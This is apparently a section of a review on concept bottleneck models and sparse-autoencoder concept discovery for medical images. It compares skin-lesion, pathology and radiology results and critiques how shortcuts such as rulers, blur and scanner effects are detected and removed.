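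## Results on skin lesions and other medical images

Dermatologists used a kind of concept bottleneck, the seven-point checklist, long before anyone built one from a neural network. The checklist is a linear classifier with seven concepts and weights simple enough to remember. A doctor examines a mole through a dermatoscope, a lit magnifier, and gives two points each for an atypical pigment network, a blue-white veil and atypical blood vessels, and one point each for irregular streaks, irregular dots, irregular blotches and signs of regression. A total of three or more suggests melanoma.

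Discovered concepts have a stronger alternative in medicine than on everyday photographs, because clinicians have already agreed on many signs of disease and need reasons that a colleague can check. But a CBM that uses those signs needs images that only specialists can label. Many diseases are also rare, so a model can miss most cases of them and still have high accuracy.

The backbone may also have learned a shortcut. If doctors tend to place a ruler beside the moles that worry them, a network can learn to associate rulers with melanoma. An algorithm that searches the network's features may then find "ruler" as a concept, which is useful to someone checking the network but should not influence a diagnosis.

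### M-CBM on seven skin diagnoses

De Santis and colleagues tested M-CBM, which names discovered features and trains new detectors for the names, on ISIC2018. They used about 10,000 images for training, 193 for validation and about 1,500 for testing. They knew of no public network trained for this task, so they trained a ResNet-50 themselves, giving rare diagnoses more weight.

Ordinary accuracy can be misleading here because one diagnosis is much more common than the others. About two-thirds of the lesions in HAM10000, the source of ISIC2018's training images, are melanocytic naevi, or ordinary moles. A model that always answered "mole" would be right about 67% of the time on HAM10000, but its balanced accuracy, which counts each diagnosis equally, would be only 14%.

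The table shows both measures at an NCC of 5. The columns for longer explanations show the published average with the five-concept result removed, as in the earlier calculation for the birds.

| Model | Accuracy, NCC = 5 | Accuracy, NCC 10–30 | Balanced accuracy, NCC = 5 | Balanced accuracy, NCC 10–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box model | 79.37% | | 75.37% | |
| M-CBM | 72.75% | 76.1% | 70.14% | 71.8% |
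| VLG-CBM, every concept in every image | 64.55% | 74.2% | 64.63% | 72.0% |
| Label-free CBM | 61.44% | 68.8% | 64.29% | 67.9% |
| DN-CBM, CLIP vision transformer | 43.92% | 58.5% | 42.47% | 55.8% |

With five concepts, M-CBM is 6.6 points less accurate than the black-box model and makes about 100 more mistakes on the test set. It still beats VLG-CBM by 8.2 points in accuracy and 5.5 in balanced accuracy. On birds, M-CBM was only three points less accurate than the black-box model.

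Most of that lead disappears when explanations can use 10 to 30 concepts. M-CBM is then about two points ahead in accuracy and level with VLG-CBM in balanced accuracy. With 1,500 test images, sampling error alone gives each accuracy a standard error of about one point, and balanced accuracy is even less certain because some diagnoses have few images. The results therefore favour M-CBM for short explanations but give little reason to prefer its concepts for longer ones.

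M-CBM's detectors also did better on their own concepts than VLG-CBM's did on theirs, with an average ROC-AUC of 80.57% against 73.37%. For the worst tenth of concepts, the averages were 66.98% and 52.92%. As on birds, each model's own labeller supplied the test labels, so the labeller's consistent mistakes don't show up in these figures.

With InternVL3.5 in place of GPT-4.1, M-CBM's average ROC-AUC fell to 74.36%, about the same as VLG-CBM's. Accuracy with five concepts fell to 67.33%, but balanced accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, to 69.26%. With 10 to 30 concepts, balanced accuracy was about 72.8%, slightly higher than with GPT-4.1.

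So M-CBM could separate the seven diagnoses almost as well with clearly worse detectors and, after merging, about half as many concepts. De Santis and colleagues suspect leakage here, as they do on birds. If they are right, the accuracy figures are weak evidence that the detectors find the signs they are named after.

### A blue-white veil, and magnesium

The explanations for one photograph of a melanoma differ much more than the accuracies do. The numbers are contributions to the predicted class.

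| Model | Prediction | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| M-CBM | melanoma | irregular dark blotches (5.0); no uniform light-to-medium brown (1.03); blue-white veil (0.76); clustered dots and globules (0.75) |
| VLG-CBM, every concept in every image | melanoma | cancer (1.17); redness (0.75) |
| Label-free CBM | vascular lesion | no dryness or scaling (1.16); no hair follicles (1.09) |
| DN-CBM, CLIP vision transformer | melanoma | magnesium (0.05); ted (0.03) |

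The blotches, veil and dots that M-CBM identified resemble three signs on the seven-point checklist. If a dermatologist agreed that all three were present, the lesion would score four points, enough to suspect melanoma. VLG-CBM also diagnosed melanoma, but its use of "cancer" as a reason is circular.

The comparison makes discovered concepts look better than it should because language models, not dermatologists, wrote the lists for Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM. Besides "warm to the touch", De Santis and colleagues found concepts in such lists that were absent from the data, such as "medical report". A dermatologist would have left both out. MIT News gives "clustered brown dots" and "variegated pigmentation" as examples of concepts a clinician might suggest for melanoma, and M-CBM's explanation of this photograph contains nearly the same phrases.

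The familiar vocabulary is also weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-4.1 can apply a dermatological term such as "blue-white veil" to a bluish patch whether or not a specialist would. De Santis and colleagues had no human concept labels for these images and could not repeat the comparison with crowdworkers that they made on birds.

For another photograph, M-CBM wrongly predicted basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, because its detector for "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" gave a high score. Setting that score to zero changed the prediction to the correct diagnosis. A dermatologist could make this correction after looking for the nests and finding none.

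However, M-CBM's scores are standardised, so a score of zero means a concept is average, not absent. Someone who saw no nests might reasonably set the score below zero, which would lower the carcinoma score further. The example also shows only that one edit can correct one diagnosis, not how often a doctor could find the right edit without already knowing the correct diagnosis.

A few minor concepts for ordinary moles refer to skin tone, and these are harder to defend. De Santis and colleagues suspect a naming error, but the same concepts could appear if skin tone varied with the diagnosis in the dataset. Better names would not fix that problem, and we can't tell from the explanation alone which cause is responsible.

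### What doctors' own signs can achieve

A classifier can use checklist signs without losing much accuracy, which the comparison on ISIC2018 could not show. Yuksekgonul and colleagues learned directions for such signs from one set of labelled dermatoscopic images, then used them in a Post-hoc CBM to separate benign from malignant lesions in HAM10000. The ROC-AUC was about 0.95, compared with 0.96 for the original network. On a smaller melanoma dataset, the gap was wider, at 0.74 against 0.82. These figures are not comparable with M-CBM's, because separating two groups is easier than choosing among seven diagnoses.

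Finding concepts in the backbone also doesn't always improve accuracy on skin lesions. *Concepts from Representations* tested its method, PCBM-ReD, on all seven diagnoses in HAM10000. PCBM-ReD got 81.39%, the same as LaBo, which gets its concepts from a language model. On average over all 11 datasets, PCBM-ReD did better than LaBo. A linear classifier on the same CLIP features got 83.18% on HAM10000.

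*Concepts from Representations* suggests that general-purpose language models struggle to describe skin tumours in specific terms, and its published examples support this. "Mix of brown, black, gray colors" is among the top three reasons given for both a basal cell carcinoma and an ordinary mole. The phrase may describe both pictures correctly, but a doctor can't use it to tell a cancer from a harmless lesion.

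Expert-labelled images could improve such names and test the detectors behind them. The dataset from which Yuksekgonul and colleagues took their signs includes labels for the blue-white veil, so researchers could use it to check whether M-CBM's detector named "blue-white veil" agrees with specialists. In SkinCon, dermatologists labelled 3,230 ordinary skin photographs for 48 clinical signs. It covers more signs than the first dataset, but fewer of those visible only through a dermatoscope.

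Even concepts chosen with expert guidance can be hard to detect if the detector has too few examples of them. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) uses 11 concepts chosen with radiologists' guidance and takes its concept labels from written X-ray reports. The detectors worked better for common concepts such as "unremarkable" than for rarer ones such as "consolidation", where fluid or other material fills part of the lung.

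### Classifiers built on features that pathologists checked

Pathologists diagnose many cancers from thin slices of tissue, which hospitals scan into images too large for an ordinary network. Several groups have looked for concepts in networks trained on small patches of these images. *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (Sun, van Midden and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProtoMIL, the clearest example of a CBM built this way.

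They trained an SAE with 2,048 units on the features of 7.7 million patches. Only 74 units were ever active, about ten of them in an average patch. For each slide, ProtoMIL gives every patch p an attention weight a_p and computes the contribution of concept i to class c as

w_ci × Σ a_p h_pi, summed over the patches

where h_pi is the concept's activation in the patch and w_ci its weight for the class. Suppose a concept has an activation of 4 in a patch with attention 0.5, an activation of 1 in a patch with attention 0.1, and none elsewhere. Its total for the slide is 2.1, so with a weight of 2 it adds 4.2 to the class score.

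A pathologist looked at the ten patches that most activated each concept and judged that 75% of the concepts found on Camelyon16 (a dataset for detecting the spread of breast cancer to lymph nodes) and 86% of those found on PANDA (prostate biopsies) captured a single feature. These results are better than most of the automatic tests on everyday images would suggest, but they come from one assessment of the strongest examples.

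ProtoMIL, which classifies images using only discovered concepts, detected tumours with an accuracy of 90.7% on Camelyon16 and 91.6% on PANDA. Four other models, which use image features instead of concepts, scored between 87.5% and 93.8% on Camelyon16 and between 88.4% and 93.9% on PANDA, so ProtoMIL was about average on both.

In *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) let pathologists determine the features' names. Gleason grading describes prostate cancer by the shape of its glands, from pattern 3 to the more aggressive pattern 5. Zafeiriou and colleagues trained an SAE on biopsies, then trained it further on tissue samples in which three pathologists had outlined structures such as cribriform glands, which look like sieves. A penalty kept the number of features per structure small. Of the 2,048 features,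 69 received names, covering six structures.

This avoids asking a language model what a feature might mean. It may also give more repeatable results than the features alone. Over seven training runs, three with newly trained SAEs, the ROC-AUC for finding five of the six structures changed by less than 0.01. For the sixth, comedonecrosis, a form of dead tissue inside tumours, it ranged from 0.719 to 0.860. On biopsies from another hospital, the cribriform features reached 0.849, compared with 0.822 for a separate network trained on the same pathologists' outlines.

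The system is not a strict CBM, because its grading network takes all 2,048 features as input, not only the named ones. Zafeiriou and colleagues therefore measured how much the network relied on the named features by setting them to zero. This removed 97.6% of the regions graded as pattern 3, 48.7% of those graded as pattern 4 and 89.9% of those graded as pattern 5. Zeroing random sets of the same number of unnamed features, matched for how often they were active, changed the number of regions by between −15% and +31%.

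The named features clearly affect the grade, but the comparison with random sets may exaggerate how much more they matter than other features. They make up 3.4% of the features but carry about 42% of the total activation in tumour tissue. The random sets were active as often as the named features, but not necessarily as strongly, so removing the named features may have been a larger change. The network also still identified about half of the pattern 4 regions without any named pattern 4 feature, so the explanation leaves out evidence the network can use.

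On one scanner, the system's grading came close to that of specialists. Zafeiriou and colleagues compared it with three pathologists using weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It penalises larger disagreements more. Kappa was between 0.746 and 0.804 for the system and each pathologist, and between 0.751 and 0.836 among the pathologists themselves.

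They also compared a network that uses the sparse features with an otherwise identical one that uses the original features. The sparse version was slightly worse at marking out patterns on biopsies from the original hospital, but better at marking out patterns 4 and 5 on biopsies from the other hospital. In this test, rewriting the features as concepts helped the classifier work on new data.

### Inspecting a medical model without replacing it

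Other researchers use discovered features only to examine an existing model. A feature can be useful for this without being good enough to base a diagnosis on.

In *Mammo-SAE*, Nakka (2025) used an SAE to examine Mammo-CLIP, a network trained on mammograms and radiology reports. In several cases, keeping only about ten of the SAE's 16,384 units nearly preserved the network's ability to detect masses or suspicious calcifications. Nakka compared the units' heat maps with regions marked in the dataset, but did not ask clinicians to judge the concepts. In the version of the network adapted for detection, some units for masses matched the marked regions fairly well, but three of the top ten did not match them at all.

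One unit responded to the background in mammograms with and without calcifications. Nakka takes this as evidence that the network partly relies on irrelevant features, but that doesn't quite follow. Nakka chose the top units by average activation, so a unit equally active in both groups would rank highly without helping to separate them. Switching off the unit and measuring the change in the prediction would test this directly.

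In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) had a medical language model describe 100 features from each of two networks applied to CT and MRI scans. A second run of the same model then had to pick the right description of each feature from five options. It succeeded for 83 features from a general-purpose network and 70 from a biomedical one, while guessing would get 20 right on average for each network. But the scans show only normal anatomy, and a description such as "abdominal CT" is much easier to recognise than a subtle sign of disease. Wesp and colleagues call evaluation by experts a key next step.

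Pathologists have taken part in two larger projects. In the first, *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues extracted about 10,000 concepts from slides of 32 types of cancer. The strongest examples of a concept were often not enough to show what it meant, so the team trained an image generator to draw the tissue as that concept gradually increased. Raising a "lymphocyte" concept, for example, produced more of these immune cells. Pathologists used both the real and the generated pictures to confirm that the concepts matched recognisable features.

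*SCALE* (Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues, 2026) also generates pictures of altered tissue, then runs the classifier on them to see whether the diagnosis changes. Six pathologists, who did not know which method had made each picture, found SCALE's more plausible in 91.7% of comparisons. They judged 96.7% of its pictures consistent with the intended diagnosis. These ratings don't establish that each discovered concept has a single meaning, because a generator that has learned what cancer looks like could produce a convincing picture of it even from a concept that mixes several meanings.

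In *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers*, Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) take concepts from outside the network, explaining each patch with a few terms from a broad bank of pathology terms. They argue that a short list written for one task is unsuitable for discovery because nobody knows beforehand which signs will matter. They test the explanations against descriptions that pathologists curated for seven tasks. The method keeps the terms familiar and lets the classifier's behaviour determine which ones appear, but it can't reveal a sign for which the bank has no term.

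### Exposing a shortcut and removing it

ProtoMIL is the most direct evidence that discovered concepts can reveal a shortcut. Sun and colleagues listed the ten concepts that contributed most on PANDA, and three had no diagnostic meaning. Those three responded to out-of-focus tissue and to the edges of the tissue sample. A list of tumour signs would not have included these concepts, and an attention map would have shown which regions the model weighted but not that blur was the reason.

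The researchers set these concepts and other artefacts to zero and retrained the classifier:

| | Camelyon16 accuracy | Camelyon16 ROC-AUC | PANDA accuracy | PANDA ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All concepts | 90.7% | 0.918 | 91.6% | 0.970 |
| Without artefacts | 92.6% | 0.913 | 91.6% | 0.964 |

The classifier did about as well without the artefacts, so there was little reason to keep them. But the test slides came from the same collections as the training slides, where any link between blur and diagnosis would still hold. The results therefore can't show whether the new classifier would be more reliable on slides from elsewhere. A better test would use slides where blur is no longer linked to the diagnosis, much as Koh and colleagues shuffled the backgrounds in their bird test.

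Some shortcuts are harder to find because they have no obvious shape. When Zafeiriou and colleagues tested their system on scans of the same biopsies from a different scanner, its agreement with two of the pathologists fell, from 0.804 to 0.660 for one and from 0.746 to 0.634 for the other. The system must therefore have been sensitive to how the scanner rendered the tissue. According to Zafeiriou and colleagues, *EXPOSE* (2026) addresses this problem by finding SAE features linked to how a slide was acquired and suppressing them before predicting whether prostate cancer will return. Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues similarly switch off concepts for artefacts such as folded tissue.

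Discovery can also pass a shortcut on to the new classifier and give it a plausible medical name. Suppose a skin-lesion network has a feature that responds to both dark blotches and rulers. GPT-4.1 might name it "irregular blotches" and label the images correctly, but if blotches and rulers often appear together, the new detector could still use the ruler. The doctor would then see irregular blotches, a sign from the checklist, as the reason for the diagnosis, even though the detector had used the ruler.

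A written list of concepts carries the same risk whenever its detectors use that network's features. Discovering concepts from the features has one advantage, which is that a separate "ruler" feature may appear and prompt someone to investigate. Deleting that concept from the last layer is not enough, because the "irregular blotches" detector can still respond to the ruler through the frozen features. One could test for this by erasing the ruler from the photographs and checking whether the blotch score falls.
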